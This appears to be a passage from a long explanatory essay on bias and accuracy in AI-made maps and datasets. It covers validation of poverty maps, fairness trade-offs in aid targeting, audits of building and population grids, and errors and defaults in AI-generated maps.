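Developers usually test a model by *cross-validation*. They divide the labelled examples into groups, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each group. If they divide the examples at random, most test points will have training points nearby. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so the model can score well by reproducing the labels of those nearby points. A good score is therefore little evidence of how accurate the model will be a hundred kilometres from the nearest label.

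One remedy is to hold out whole blocks of land from training and test the model on them. This can change the result greatly. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a model of forest biomass in central Africa whose R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how it was tested. In Sri Lanka, however, holding out whole groups of neighbouring divisions lowered recall only from 87% to 83%.

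Statisticians disagree about block testing. In 2021, Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues argued that it can greatly underestimate a map's accuracy, because it makes the model predict across gaps that don't exist in the real task. Linnenbrink and colleagues reran and extended Wadoux's simulation, and found that each side was right in some cases. Random testing works well when the labels are scattered randomly over the mapped area, but it makes the map look better than it is when the labels are clustered. They recommend choosing the test groups so that the distances between training and test points resemble those over which the model will have to predict in use.

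*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports scores from both random and block testing and treats them as bounds on the true performance. Reporting both is good practice, but the true performance can fall outside that range. In one of Zaytar and colleagues' runs, in Vaucluse in southern France, the labels came mostly from low-lying parcels. Random testing gave 0.903 and block testing 0.887, while the true figure was 0.769. Both scores were too high because, however the researchers divided the labels, they were still testing mainly on low ground.

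In that run, giving more weight to the under-sampled kinds of parcel brought the estimate to 0.775. Under the most damaging habit in each of the five regions, weighting cut the largest average error from 0.18 to 0.07. Weighting can fail if a kind of place has no labels. The only unbiased test uses a random sample of the whole mapped area, which means sending people to the places that are expensive to reach.

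### Why estimated maps pull extremes toward the average

Even with representative data and perfect labels, an estimated map would make poor places look richer than they are and rich places look poorer, by an amount we can work out with simple algebra.

Let *y* be a district's true wealth and *p* the model's prediction. A least-squares model makes the average squared error as small as possible. At that point its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with its predictions, because otherwise the model could use the correlation to improve. So

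*y = p + e*,

where *e* is the error and has no correlation with *p*. The variance of *y* (a measure of how spread out the true values are) is then the variance of *p* plus the variance of *e*. R² is the variance of *p* divided by the variance of *y*.

Now draw a graph with true wealth along the bottom and predicted wealth up the side. The slope of the best straight line is the covariance of *p* and *y* divided by the variance of *y*. Since *e* is uncorrelated with *p*, that covariance is just the variance of *p*, and the slope is R². If the relation is roughly a straight line, then

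*expected prediction = mean + R² × (true value − mean)*.

If the average district in a country scores 50 and a model has an R² of 0.5, the map will on average show a district with a true score of 30 at 40, which is 10 points below the mean instead of 20. A programme that helps every district shown at 35 or less will probably miss such a district. A district would need a true score of 20 for its expected prediction to be 35.

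Real models behave much like this. In a 2025 paper on debiasing, Pettersson and colleagues trained models of African wealth with an R² of about 0.75 and measured an average slope of 0.79. The two numbers don't match exactly because a neural network trained on limited data meets the conditions only approximately.

The same map can pass a different test for bias. The districts that the model shows at 40 have true scores that average 40, because the model's errors average zero at any given prediction. An official who uses the map to judge how poor those districts are will therefore be right on average. It is also true that the map is biased against the residents of a district whose true score is 30, because their test compares the map with that true score.

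Pettersson and colleagues also tried another team's training method, which penalises errors at the extremes. It raised the slope to 0.99, very close to the ideal of 1, but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70, so a team competing for the highest R² would have no reason to adopt it.

### Who loses when poverty maps guide aid

By 2023, governments and aid organisations had used satellite-based poverty maps to help target assistance in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, examined how such maps represent urban and rural areas. They used surveys from ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Peru and the United States. In each country they trained a simple model on satellite image features from three-quarters of the regions and tested it on the rest.

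At the national level, the correlation between the models' predicted ranking of regions and the true ranking was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was usually lower within cities alone or within the countryside alone, and in every country at least one of these two correlations was well below the national figure. Much of the models' apparent skill at recognising poverty probably came from telling town from country. That distinction is a decent guide to wealth in most places, but it doesn't help in choosing between two slums.

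The researchers then simulated aid programmes that selected the poorest 20% of regions. In eight countries, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have with the true figures. The pull toward the average explains much of this, since it makes poor rural regions look richer. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas got 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth and urbanisation are less closely linked there, and the models seem to have missed poor people in cities because they had learned to associate built-up places with wealth.

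These two errors need different corrections. Aiken and colleagues tried shifting the urban and rural predictions so that each group's average matched the survey. This moved aid towards rural areas in every country, which often helped but could make things worse where the models were already missing the urban poor. Setting separate eligibility cut-offs for urban and rural areas worked better. Both methods needed reliable information on which regions were urban, and the benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers used a model's predictions instead.

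A later model, which mapped smaller areas in Sri Lanka, ranked divisions less accurately within cities (a correlation of 0.52) than within the countryside (0.76), as earlier models had. Algama and colleagues also tested whether it did worse in places unlike their surroundings, such as a poor pocket in a rich district. The average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. However, the overall correlation between difference and error was weak, and the measure of difference counts rich pockets as well as poor ones. Telling the model how each division's satellite data differed from its neighbours' made almost no difference. Changing the data it used improved the map as a whole more. Among larger divisions, the model identified 86% of the 25 with the fewest assets when it used phone records and satellite data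 together, against 69% when it used satellite data without images or phone records.

In 2026, Pettersson and colleagues published a method that leaves a neighbourhood unclassified when the model's estimate is too uncertain. The method takes a poverty line and sets limits on the share of poor neighbourhoods wrongly placed above it and the share of better-off neighbourhoods wrongly placed below it. With both limits at 5%, it classified 69% of neighbourhoods and marked the rest "indeterminate", so that an agency could survey them before deciding. In simulations for 17 countries, using these classifications and surveying only the indeterminate neighbourhoods delivered more aid per eligible recipient than surveying everyone or giving to everyone.

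Those limits hold on average over all neighbourhoods, but a particular group can still do worse. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows this with satellite predictions of wealth for 2,664 urban and 4,871 rural places. Error ranges based on only one group were too narrow when applied to both, so they contained the true value too rarely. All of these studies compare maps with surveys or simulate a programme. They show who would probably lose, and by how much, but they do not follow real households that went without aid.

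### Why fair maps can conflict with each other

Researchers who study *spatial fairness* hold that location alone should not decide how a model treats people, because location can stand in for race or income. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) describes a method that adapts a statistical scan epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. The adapted scan looks for areas where a model gives favourable results unusually often or rarely.

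*Spatial Fairness* (2024), a position paper, objects that such tests consider only location. American law forbids discrimination against protected groups but generally allows two places to be treated differently, so a test should check who lives in the places that do badly. *B-Fair* (2026) likewise stresses that locations have a history of segregation and unequal investment. A test that expects the same result everywhere would also fail a perfectly accurate poverty map, because poverty really is clustered. Comparing a map's *errors* between places makes more sense, but there are several ways to do that, and they can conflict.

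Suppose a country has 1,000 villages, of which 500 are poor, and 1,000 urban neighbourhoods, of which 100 are poor. A map finds 80% of the poor places in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

- **Villages:** the map correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, so 89% of the flagged villages are poor.
- **Urban neighbourhoods:** the map correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 90, so 47% of the flagged neighbourhoods are poor.

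Recall is equal, meaning that a poor place has the same chance of being found in town or country. But more than half of the urban flags are wrong, compared with about a tenth of the rural ones. To make urban flags as reliable as rural ones, the mapmaker would have to flag only the clearest urban cases, perhaps 45 neighbourhoods, of which 40 are poor. Urban recall would then drop from 80% to 40%.

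Better tuning can't remove the conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this for scores that estimate how likely something is. They considered three conditions. The first is that a score means the same thing in both groups, so that 70% of the places scoring 0.7 are poor in each. The other two are that poor places get the same average score in both groups, and that places that aren't poor do too. All three can hold only if the two groups have the same rate of poverty or the predictions are perfect. A more accurate model can still narrow the gaps, so a bad map is worth improving.

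Equal benefit is a separate aim from equal recall. If the model finds 95% of the buildings in both areas of the town of 1,000 buildings, the settlement gets its correct 10% of the aid. But if ten people live in each settlement building and four in each formal one, the settlement has 1,000 of the town's 4,600 residents, or 22%. Each of them then gets 40% as much aid as a resident of the formal districts. Recall can also be made equal by making the map worse, for example by hiding formal buildings until only 60% of them remain. That would correct the settlement's share of the aid, but it would not help anyone plan an evacuation.

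Which aim should come first depends on the use. A vaccination team can tolerate some wasted trips and needs high recall everywhere. An agency that pays out money based on a flag has more reason to worry about false flags. The publisher of a general building layer doesn't know which of these users will download it, and one cut-off can't suit both. Google publishes the confidence scores, so the agency can raise the cut-off, but the vaccination team can't lower it because the published file has nothing below 0.65.

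## Which places and people do machine-made datasets leave out?

A vaccination team using Google's building layer can't tell how many houses fell below the cut-off, or whose they were. To find out, auditors have to compare the layer with *reference data*, which is better information about the same places, such as hand-drawn building outlines. They then check whether the errors affect some groups more than others. Reference data is expensive to collect and often has gaps of its own.

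### What the datasets rest on

Not every gap in a digital map comes from AI. If a population map shows nobody in a valley, a neural network may have missed the houses, but it is also possible that census workers never went there. The datasets that researchers audit most often rely on machine learning to different degrees:

| Dataset | What it shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google Open Buildings, Microsoft building footprints | Building outlines | Deep learning on satellite images |
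| OpenStreetMap | Building outlines, roads and much else | Mostly volunteers' drawing, plus some imported data |
| Overture Maps, GlobalBuildingAtlas | Building outlines | Mixtures of OpenStreetMap and machine-made layers |
| TEMPO (Microsoft) | Building density, in a grid | Deep learning on satellite images |
| GHSL (European Commission) | Built-up area, in a grid | An older form of machine learning on satellite images |
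| GHS-POP | Population, in a grid | Census counts, placed where GHSL shows buildings |
| WorldPop | Population, in a grid | Census counts, placed by a machine-learning model using clues such as night-time lights |
| LandScan, GRUMP | Population, in a grid | Census counts, placed by older models using similar clues |
| Gridded Population of the World | Population, in a grid | Census counts, spread evenly over each census area |

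The population grids all start from census counts, and a model only estimates where people live within each district. The model can put a village's residents in the wrong place, but if they are missing from the count, the error comes from the census.

These products reuse one another's data. TEMPO, for example, was trained partly on Google's and Overture's buildings. Two layers that both show an empty hillside may therefore not be independent evidence that it is empty.

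### Tanzania, the Philippines and Malawi

In *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024) tested building layers from Google, Microsoft, Overture and OpenStreetMap in Tanzania and the Philippines. Relief organisations might use such layers after a disaster where local data are scarce. The auditors created the reference data by hand for a mix of areas, including rural, urban and poorer ones, according to *From Bias to Accountability* (Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues, 2025). The layers were less accurate in these countries than the auditors had expected.

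The audit measured fairness as *equality of opportunity*, or equal recall across groups. It compared areas by wealth, population density, building size, and whether they were urban or rural. The urban-rural gap was the largest, and Matuszczyk and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that global layers miss rural buildings.

In Tanzania, OpenStreetMap, which is made by volunteers, and Overture, which includes OpenStreetMap's buildings, did especially badly on wealth and density, so software alone can't explain the unfairness there. One possible reason is that volunteers map places that an aid project or a disaster has brought to their attention. Google's layer (with a cut-off of 0.7) and OpenStreetMap had the best balance of missed and false buildings, and Google's was more consistent from one map tile to the next.

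The wealth comparison used the Relative Wealth Index, which is itself an estimated map, from *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. If that map puts some poor areas in the richer group, the audit will tend to understate the real gap between richer and poorer areas. The biases also differed between the two countries and between datasets, so a dataset's performance in Tanzania is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

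A 2024 audit by Masinde and colleagues, as summarised by Matuszczyk and colleagues, examined an AI system for judging which houses in Malawi were vulnerable to floods. Thatched roofs were scarce in the system's training data, and it detected them less often than metal ones. It also classed every wall as brick or concrete, so it misclassified the 26% of houses built of something else. House types in Malawi often go with ethnicity or tradition, so a system that misses thatched roofs can leave out particular groups of people. The auditors advised against using the system.

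### Newer building layers

Researchers published three larger comparisons of building datasets between July and September 2026. Their results differ on whether the datasets include too few buildings or too many.

*Global Building Area Estimation Products* used a reference set of 1.49 million buildings, which analysts had labelled by hand and which other analysts had then checked. It reports these errors in total building area:

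| | Overture | GlobalBuildingAtlas | TEMPO | GHSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | +0.4% | +2% | +14% | +131% |
| Asia | −37% | −21% | −11% | +10% |
| North America | −5% | −4% | −3% | +41% |
| South America | −13% | +2% | −8% | +8% |
| Oceania | −5% | −5% | −3% | +20% |

Overture often puts buildings in the wrong places in Africa, although its total for the continent looks almost perfect. Across small grid cells, its R² was 0.62 in Africa, compared with 0.88 in North America. GHSL's R² in Africa was −0.37, so its estimates were worse than assigning every cell the average value.

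The reference data could distort these results in two ways. The labelled images date from 2010 to 2020, so a newer layer's total could include buildings constructed since then, which would hide some of the buildings it missed. The analysts labelled visible walls as well as roofs, which makes tall buildings look larger than their ground area, so part of the shortfall in dense Asian cities may not be real.

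Balogun and colleagues found the opposite error in Overture and GlobalBuildingAtlas, which each contained about 16% more buildings than the reference data in the typical study area. But the third outline product they tested, 3D-GloBFP, typically missed more than half of the real buildings, with a median recall of 0.449.

Overture's good results in that comparison call for some caution because much of the reference data came from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which organises volunteers to map places for aid work. Overture includes OpenStreetMap's buildings, so the test partly compared OpenStreetMap with itself, as Balogun and colleagues acknowledge. Overture scored lower against SpaceNet 7, a separate set of hand-drawn outlines, even though two outlines there counted as the same building if their shared area was at least 25% of their combined area, instead of the usual 50%. SpaceNet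 7's coarser images may explain some of the drop.

The third comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* (2026), covers 11 datasets in ten cities, including Chongqing, Durban and Melbourne. Trained interpreters outlined more than 200,000 buildings by hand. On average the datasets contained 34% too few buildings but only 14.9% too little building area, as would happen if they missed small buildings or merged neighbouring ones. The researchers chose established districts and left out rapidly growing urban fringes so that new construction wouldn't distort the results. New informal settlements often grow on those fringes, where the datasets may be less accurate.

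These studies tested different products in different places, so findings of "too many" and "too few" can both be right. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* (2024) had already reported that settlement maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft often differ. An agency can send someone to check the places where the maps differ, though the difference alone doesn't show which map is wrong.

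### Isolated houses and crowded districts

Places can be missing from a map because they are too sparse or too dense. Balogun and colleagues tested four gridded products by checking whether each cell with buildings appeared as built-up. Scores were generally highest where there were more than 300 buildings per square kilometre and lowest where there were fewer than 20, where a lone farm can be missed completely.

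Machine-made datasets estimate the amount of building area less accurately in crowded places. In *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, Overture's R² fell from 0.67 in less dense areas to 0.46 in cells with at least 1,500 people per square kilometre. Overture, GlobalBuildingAtlas and TEMPO all underestimated building area most in those crowded cells. A crowded settlement is therefore likely to appear on the map, but with less building area than it actually has.

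Many informal settlements are this dense, and their buildings can also be too small for some audits to count. Balogun and colleagues included Cape Town's informal settlements in their reference data, but they set a minimum building size of 20 square metres, which would exclude many of the shacks there.

The training data are part of the problem. Long (2026), in *Building and Road Recognition in Dense Urban Informal Settlements*, argues that existing datasets mostly show formal districts. His dataset covers 126 urban villages in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. These are former farming villages that the cities have grown around, with very narrow lanes and buildings that almost touch. Current models had trouble with his images, but this doesn't tell us how many such buildings Google's or Microsoft's published layers omit.

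Okyere, Lu and Brunn (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality*, compared Google's and Microsoft's published building datasets with OpenStreetMap in Accra, Nairobi, Caracas, Berlin and Houston. The datasets agreed closely in Berlin and Houston, and the researchers concluded that Accra and Caracas may be under-represented. But the study used OpenStreetMap as the reference, so a mismatch in Accra may mean that volunteer mappers missed a building that the software found. Only an independent survey could show which dataset was wrong.

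Official records can cause the same problem. *SLUM-i* (2026) uses Lahore's government register of informal settlements, 266 of which two people traced on satellite images. The paper notes that land outside these outlines is unlisted and that nobody has verified it as formal. If a model finds a real settlement that the register left out, the test will count it as a false detection. Tuning the model to raise its score could then teach it to repeat the register's omissions.

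Population grids are also less reliable in slums, because their cells can be larger than the settlement. *Assessing the Quality of Gridded Population Data* (2020) compares WorldPop and LandScan with counts made on the ground in deprived communities. Including cells that only partly overlapped a community overestimated its population, while excluding them left many communities with no estimate. The paper also cites a finding that GHSL's products tended to underestimate the built-up area of slums in Kampala, an error that would affect any population grid that relies on them.

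### Are rural people missing or misplaced?

The most widely reported audit of population grids is *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, *Nature Communications*, 2025). When a dam is going to flood a valley, national authorities usually record how many people they resettle. Láng-Ritter and colleagues realised that these records could serve as a head count independent of the census.

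The researchers added up the people that each grid placed inside the outline of each of 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. For each reservoir, they used a population map from five to nine years before the dam was finished. Because the outlines were on average 18.8% too small, they multiplied the totals by 1.23. They then compared the result with the number of people resettled. If the authorities had resettled 4,000 people and a grid showed 1,880, the error would be −53%.

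WorldPop had the smallest overall error of the five population grids, followed by Gridded Population of the World (−65%), GRUMP (−67%), LandScan (−68%) and GHS-POP (−84%). Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspected that the main cause was incomplete censuses, since all five grids depend on them. They also asked whether global population estimates might miss a significant part of humanity.

The results don't suggest that machine learning was the main cause of the errors. WorldPop uses it and had the smallest error, while Gridded Population of the World, which spreads census counts evenly, ranked in the middle. The exception is GHS-POP, which puts people only where GHSL shows buildings. Láng-Ritter and colleagues think it did worst because GHSL had missed most rural buildings.

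In a reply to the study, several producers of the grids (Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) argue that it counts misplaced people as missing. The models treat lakes and reservoirs as unchanging. If the map a model uses shows a valley under water, the model places the valley's residents on dry land nearby, even for years before the dam existed. The producers estimate that this affects less than 2% of the world's rural population.

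WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, a summary of the reply, adds that the differences between the datasets largely disappear if the comparison extends five kilometres beyond each reservoir. This is consistent with the grids placing residents nearby, but it doesn't show that the census counted everyone, because all of the grids use census counts and would share any gaps in them.

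Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Billions uncounted* that some residents leave long before a dam is finished. At Brombachsee in Germany, the project took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought the settlements soon after it began. A grid that correctly showed the valley as empty ten years before completion would look wrong. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had found similar results using population maps from 10 to 14 years before completion, but even those maps would be too late for a project like Brombachsee.

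Koebe and colleagues also point to the Rothsee reservoir, where only about 13 people remained. An estimate of seven or eight would be off by only about five or six people, but that is a large percentage error. This is a good objection to the study's figures for Germany, which cover only three reservoirs. It matters less for the headline figures, which are totals for all the valleys, so tiny places hardly affect them.

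China is a bigger problem for those headline figures, because it has 203 of the 307 areas. Without China, GRUMP's error shrinks from −67% to −12%, while WorldPop's grows from −53% to −71%. The grids together still show too few people, as Láng-Ritter and colleagues reported, but the ranking changes completely and the best grid no longer misses half of the people. Láng-Ritter and colleagues' recommendation to use WorldPop for large-scale rural work is hard to defend on this evidence.

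The two sides now disagree less than the headlines suggest. On 24 November 2026 the researchers added a note to Aalto University's press release about their work, *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*. They wrote that people whom the grids put in the wrong place have not necessarily gone uncounted, and that the study does not quantify the effect on the world population total. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that billions of people are missing from that total.

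A population grid can do harm by putting people in the wrong place, even when its total is correct. Imagine a district of 10,000 people, with 8,000 in a town and 2,000 in hamlets that the satellite layer doesn't show. A grid based on that layer puts all 10,000 in the town, so someone using it to plan vaccine deliveries will send nothing to the hamlets. Koebe and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of small rural settlements. In evidence unrelated to dams, *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) similarly reports that GHS-POP puts too many people in the centres of Mexican cities and too few on the outskirts.

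### How little anyone has checked in Europe

Rich countries have good surveys and censuses, but their data may still be poorly audited. Matuszczyk and colleagues looked for audits of European spatial data and found only a few. These covered topics such as elevation, land cover and sealed surfaces (ground under roads and buildings), and almost none examined GeoAI.

About 92% of the datasets in INSPIRE, the European Union's shared system for spatial data, come from German sources. This doesn't prove bias, because Germany may publish more than its neighbours or divide the same information into more files. The imbalance would become a problem if a developer trained a model on whatever was easiest to download and then used it in Romania.

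Their review also covers a 2022 audit of *geoparsing*, in which software finds place names in text and puts them on a map. Newsrooms and relief agencies can use it to plot incidents from news reports or social media. The four systems tested missed more than half of the place names, and their median location error was over 1,000 kilometres. Accuracy was highest in the United States, the United Kingdom and Malaysia, and low in South America, India and the Middle East. Language models have improved so much since 2022 that the error rates are probably out of date. That improvement doesn't necessarily mean the regional gap has closed, but a new audit could check this fairly cheaply.

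### Places that AI has put on the map

Newer machine-made datasets can also include places that earlier ones missed. In *Mapping the world population one building at a time*, the researchers compared their new settlement map, made with deep learning, with two earlier maps based on satellite data. They divided a rural part of Malawi into cells roughly 60 metres across and checked how many of the cells with buildings appeared as settled on each map. The share was 4% for GHSL, 6% for the Global Urban Footprint and 84% for the new map.

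The team was testing its own product in a single area, and the results date from 2017. The earlier maps were also largely automated, so the comparison shows what finer images and deep learning added to older software, not a gain over official surveyors or volunteers. The Tanzanian audit comes closer to measuring that gain, because it found wider wealth gaps in OpenStreetMap than in Google's layer.

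In a poster comparing African building datasets, Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues report that new machine-made layers have made more data available for rural areas and informal settlements. Google's layer covers 58 million square kilometres, far more than any organisation could map by hand in a few years.

Mapping more houses doesn't automatically produce a better count of the people in them. The deep-learning map that did well in Malawi is also the basis of a population grid. Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite a later large-scale study in which that grid showed even fewer rural people than WorldPop and LandScan did. Better detection can place people in the right hamlet on the map, but the number of people still comes from the census.

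There is less evidence that residents benefit. Graham and Annkah (2025), who both work at Google, write in *How Open Buildings is enabling Healthcare delivery in Africa* that Google's data help plan clinics and prioritise vaccine outreach in Nigeria. A stronger test would compare vaccination rates in districts where health workers had the data with rates in similar districts where they didn't.

### A perfect map, the previous map or no map

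The new Malawi map missed 16% of the cells with buildings, but it found 14 to 21 times as many of these cells as the earlier maps did. If the area had not been mapped before, the new map's value would depend on what people would have done without it, which recall doesn't measure.

Someone deciding whether to use a map should compare it with the realistic alternative, which is often the previous map. No perfect map is available, and refusing to use anything less would have left rural Malawi with a recall of 0.06. But a perfect map is the right standard for working out who is still missing and what the publisher ought to fix or disclose, because a company can't answer a complaint from the missing 16% by saying that the last map was worse.

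Even comparing a new map with the previous one can mislead if recall is the only measure. In the imaginary town, an agency divides $100,000 between areas in proportion to their number of mapped buildings. If its old map showed half of the buildings everywhere, the informal settlement had 50 of the 500 mapped buildings and got $10,000, its correct share. The new map shows 95% of the formal buildings and 60% of the settlement's. It is more complete in both places, but the settlement now gets only about $6,600. A vaccination team would have good reason to prefer the new map because it shows 10 more of the settlement's buildings, but the residents would have good reason to object if the agency used it to divide the money.

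It is harder to say what would happen with no map. An agency might never come, in which case almost any map would help residents who want to be found. But it might also send a team to walk the lanes with someone who lives there, and the team could find all 100 buildings. If a machine-made map replaces that visit, the right comparison is with the visit, and the map does worse.

The right comparison also changes as better data appear. An agency that used GHSL to locate African villages in 2015 had few global alternatives. In 2026 it can choose TEMPO, which overstates Africa's building area by 14% instead of 131%, or check several layers against each other. The agency may now be able to avoid errors that it couldn't in 2015, and it would need a reason for accepting them.

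## Whose picture of the world do generated maps repeat?

If an agency has two conflicting layers of building data, it can send someone to check which is correct. A map from an image model usually has no such data behind it, only the pictures the model learned from. Anyone judging the map therefore has to ask which earlier maps it repeats, as well as whether it is accurate.

### DALL·E 2 and its flags

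Kang, Zhang and Roth (2023) made one of the first studies of generated maps, *The Ethics of AI-Generated Maps*. They generated 4,675 maps with DALL·E 2, an image model from OpenAI. Each request followed a template that named a type of map, a region, and sometimes a style or a setting such as a table or a football field. The regions were the seven continents, 100 countries and the 50 US states. For comparison, they gathered 8,200 maps from Google searches and an earlier collection, and treated these as human-designed. They chose the countries by the size of their economies, so the study provides little evidence of how DALL·E 2 drew the poorest ones.

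Kang and colleagues had four concerns about the generated maps:

- **Inaccuracy.** County borders in California were distorted, and the square frame cut the coasts off many maps of the United States.
- **Misleading content.** Some labels looked like place names but weren't words. One map added land to the east of Michigan, and another added territory to the west of Japan.
- **Unanticipated features.** A request for a "heat map" produced something that glowed like lava. A request for a physical map of North Korea "on the pavement" produced a map covered in North Korean flags, which nobody had asked for.
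- **Irreproducibility.** The same request for a map of Wisconsin produced four maps with different outlines.

These concerns are the researchers' impressions from looking through the maps. They didn't count how many maps had each fault. The flags are the most striking example, because they suggest that the model linked the country so closely to its government's symbols that it put them even on a map of mountains. But the flags appear on one published map, and the researchers don't report whether a request for France on the pavement also produced them. They also made what they call an anecdotal observation that Wisconsin's outline varied more than California's, and suspected that the model had seen fewer maps of Wisconsin.

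In the part of the study that rests on measurement, Kang and colleagues trained a neural network to tell generated maps from human-designed ones. It correctly classified 90.8% of 1,929 test maps, compared with the 64% it would have got right by labelling every map human-designed. It caught 88% of the generated maps and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the human-designed ones.

That rate of false alarms would be a problem on a website where only one map in 100 is generated. Out of 10,000 maps, the detector would catch 88 of the 100 generated ones and wrongly flag about 740 of the rest, so roughly nine in ten of the maps it flagged would not be generated. It may also have learned clues that have little to do with cartography. Kang and colleagues resized every image to a small square, which would have squashed many web maps but not DALL·E 2's already square pictures. They did not test any other image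 model.

### Generated maps in 2025 and 2026

Sobczak and Gołębiowska compared more tools in a newer paper, *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps*, for a European cartography conference in September 2026. They had eight popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Midjourney, draw 88 maps each, 704 in all. Most were thematic maps, which show how something such as temperature or population density varies from place to place. Each request specified the topic, area, type of map and colour scale, and asked for a title, a legend, labels and borders.

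Titles, style, layout and coverage of the requested area scored best, while the data, place names and borders scored worst. The tools were therefore better at making a picture look like a finished map than at providing the information a reader would consult it for. The choice of tool affected quality most, followed by the area shown. The published abstract ranks the elements without giving scores, so it doesn't show how bad the worst ones were. The researchers picked tools that were popular between 2023 and 2025, and some current models may do better.

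Some AI tools can now draw a familiar map accurately. In August 2026, after a Kentucky school gave students a map that called their state "Venecky", a reporter asked four chatbots to map the United States for Gizmodo's *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (2026). ChatGPT, Grok and Claude drew accurate maps, but Gemini put a state called "Nontana" beside Montana. The test was informal, and the United States is probably one of the easiest countries for a model to draw.

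*How to spot AI maps*, a blog post by warmapper about maps of conflict in the Sahel, shows examples with invented countries, including a second Burkina Faso. In July 2026, the US State Department showed a map of Africa that mislabeled its countries at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro. Nigeria was landlocked in the Sahara, and Ivory Coast was on the other side of the continent. The image carried a watermark that signals the use of OpenAI's tools, according to *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

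Two maps are too few to establish that OpenAI's models draw the United States better than Africa, especially as the State Department's request and the model it used are unknown. Some gap is likely, though. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, cites a test of 20 language models in which the error rate for facts about countries was 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. To test maps fairly, researchers would ask one model many times for the same kind of map of each continent and count the errors.

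Models can often describe geography better than they can draw it. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky gave one model's written list of South-East Asian language families an A- but thought much less of its attempts to map the region (*Gen AI Draws Terrible Maps of Southeast Asia*, 2025). *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a review of image generators, describes requests for a game board of exactly 8 by 8 tiles and for a metro map. Both pictures looked right at a glance but had the spatial relations wrong. A reasoning model could point out such mistakes when given the picture, though the image generator couldn't avoid making them. Drawing errors may therefore become rarer as developers have one model check another's work.

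### Eleven cartographers in Switzerland

An image model can also start from real geography. The one in Affolter, Hurni and Wu's *Generative AI in Map-Making* (2025) receives a plan of actual roads, rivers and buildings and paints over it in the style of a Swiss national map. The team blanked out all lettering during training because image models often produce illegible text.

Eleven professional cartographers then tried to tell the model's maps from real ones. They almost always could when they saw a real map beside its imitation. With single tiles in the modern Swiss style, they did little better than chance. They recognised 51% of the real tiles, and 58% of the tiles they called real were real. They also often failed to spot imitations in a nineteenth-century style, although these matched the actual features poorly, with an average overlap of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the cartographers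 said this was because old maps have imperfections, which make it hard to tell an AI's mistakes from an engraver's.

In interviews after trying a research prototype, eight of the 11 cartographers (73%) had ethical or practical concerns about fully trusting or relying on AI-generated maps. Because the group was small and was responding to a prototype, the figure can't be generalized to the profession or to ChatGPT. The cartographers worried about missing and distorted features, and warned that a misplaced political border could start a dispute.

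### Agents that leave out a step

*Agentic Hazard Mapper* (2026) notes that mapping agents reduce the risk of invented geography because they plot existing data. The remaining risk is that the agent does the wrong analysis.

*GISAgentBench* (2026) tests for this with 349 tasks based on questions working analysts asked on a forum. Its developers moved each task to a new location so that agents couldn't find a published answer, then compared the agents' results with a reference solution. The best of six agents fully solved 32.7% of the tasks, far below agents' success rates on some earlier test sets. Most failures came from skipping steps or doing them in the wrong order.

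An error like this may not be visible on the map. If an agent mapping villages far from a clinic fails to remove clinics that have closed, villages near a closed clinic will appear to have health care. The benchmark is also a poor guide to how well agents perform where data are patchy, because most of its test areas are in the United States.

### Why Vienna is always the same cathedral

An accurate picture of a place can still be narrow. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study what kind of world AI systems construct as closely as they study whether those systems get facts right. Much of this work concerns *defaults*, which Liu and colleagues define in their review as the tendency of generative AI to disproportionately favour prototypical places. For example, when researchers repeatedly asked a version of ChatGPT to name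 a country, it tended to answer "Canada".

In an early test, Liu, Janowicz and colleagues had DALL·E 2 draw forests in larger regions and in the smaller regions inside them. *Uncovering Regional Defaults from Photorealistic Forests* (2024) compares these pictures to find out which places the model treated as typical.

In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) gave six OpenAI models the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times each, in separate sessions, and noted the main landmark in every picture. GPT Image 1 showed St. Stephen's Cathedral in 29 of its 30 pictures and another church, the Karlskirche, in the remaining one.

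To measure variety, the researchers borrowed a family of formulas that ecologists use for species. One of them is

*D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )*,

where each *p* is the share of pictures showing a particular landmark. If five landmarks each appear in a fifth of the pictures, *D* is 5. For GPT Image 1 the shares are 29/30 and 1/30, so *D* is about 1.07. Its 30 pictures have hardly more variety than a single landmark would.

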